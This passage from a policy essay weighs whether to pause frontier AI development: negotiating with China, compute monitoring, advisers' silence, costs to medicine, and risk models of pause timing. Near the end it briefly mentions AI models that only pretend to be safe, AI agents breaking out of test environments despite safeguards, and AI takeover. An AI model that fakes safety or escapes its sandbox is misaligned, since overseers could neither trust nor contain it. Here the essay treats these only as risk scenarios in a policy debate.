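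Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, wants the United States to find out whether China would accept an agreement rather than assume it would refuse. In his reply to Amodei, he recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a deal. He would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei also wants talks, but without pausing first.

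The first step in this plan would be fairly simple. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could require companies to use all their computing power for inference for a time. China's response would then be evidence of whether an agreement is likely. The forecast that it is unlikely would look weaker if China let inspectors into one large data centre in return for access to an American one, and much stronger if China used the pause to speed up. The United States would lose part of its lead, so a short pause makes more sense.

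Governments can also prepare before they decide whether to pause. *The Closing Window* (2026) is about keeping the option to restrain AI, for example by moving large groups of chips into monitored data centres and tracking new chips. A government that opposes a pause today could still take these steps in case it changes its mind.

### How calling a pause infeasible can help to make it so

Political willingness to pause depends partly on how willing people think others are. Leahy and Gabe describe insiders who privately wish that AGI progress would stop but publicly argue for something else, and they think this does harm. They say that hiding your beliefs in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever your intentions. They also think that insiders who stay silent make it harder for others to call for a halt.

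Suppose 60 of a government's 100 advisers privately favour a pause, but each will say so only if at least 20 others already have. None of them will speak first, so a minister will conclude that a pause has no support. If 20 of them spoke anyway, the other 40 would follow, and the minister would learn that a majority favours a pause, even though no adviser had changed their opinion. Advisers who hide their support and call a pause politically infeasible are therefore helping to make it infeasible.

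This can explain only obstacles that consist of opinions. Speaking out will not reveal a hidden training run or stop training from becoming more efficient. The accusation also doesn't fit Amodei, who says openly that a pause is undesirable. An adviser who honestly expects governments to refuse is not lying when she says so. She misleads people only if she lets them infer that she would not want a pause, which she could avoid by saying "I would favour a pause, but I don't expect China to agree".

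Leahy and Gabe also call this silence a terrible strategy, which is harder to establish. An adviser who demands a halt may lose influence that she could have used to win some modest rules. An anonymous survey could at least show how common the silence is by comparing what policymakers and AI researchers want with what they say in public. Free Beacon reports that thousands of AI company employees have signed a letter asking Washington to support work on the tools needed to pace AI development. This suggests that insiders have become less afraid to speak, although they did not ask for a halt.

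### Whether a pause would be worth the cost

A pause that governments could agree on, verify and maintain might still be a bad idea. It would disrupt enormous investments. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of this might not be wasted, because companies could still earn money from their existing models. But Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday warn that, without regulation, a pause could turn today's frontier developers into privileged monopolists. In their Mint article, they do not estimate what a pause would cost, and they leave policymakers to decide whether to have one. Some critics have the more basic worry that a body powerful enough to enforce a pause everywhere could become a tyranny.

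Delayed medical progress could be the greatest harm from a pause. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Suppose a ten-year pause would delay treatments that would have saved 10 million lives a year, or 100 million in total. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the pause would have to reduce its probability by 100 million ÷ 8 billion, or 1.25 percentage points, to save as many lives as the delay would lose. A pause might delay far fewer cures, because scientists would keep using existing models. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a pause for a much smaller reduction in risk.

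Whether a pause would reduce risk depends on when it happens and what continues in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a 12-month pause by a developer whose computing power keeps growing. While the developer waits, its current model still carries some risk. Afterwards, the developer catches up quickly, spending less time at the dangerous stages in between. On the paper's scale of accumulated risk, a pause at the start adds 0.028 during the wait and avoids 0.201 later. If the pause starts later, the developer's current model is more dangerous during the wait. The added and avoided risks are equal for a pause that begins 12.8 months in, and any later pause raises the total risk. A hardwired pause would largely prevent the rapid catch-up, since manufacturers would not be adding training chips.

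The benefit of a pause also depends on how much danger would remain without one. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland thinks he relies too little on international coordination for this. Both could learn from how well safety methods work as models improve. If developers found a way to detect models that only pretend to be safe, and the method stayed reliable on more capable models, a long pause would be harder to justify. If AI agents kept breaking out of their test environments despite stronger safeguards, Amodei's third reason would be much less convincing.

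A pause also has to be better than less demanding ways of gaining time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of their computing power that companies may use to make AI more capable. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and recommend using it to set up a more lasting system, such as the one in MIRI's draft agreement.
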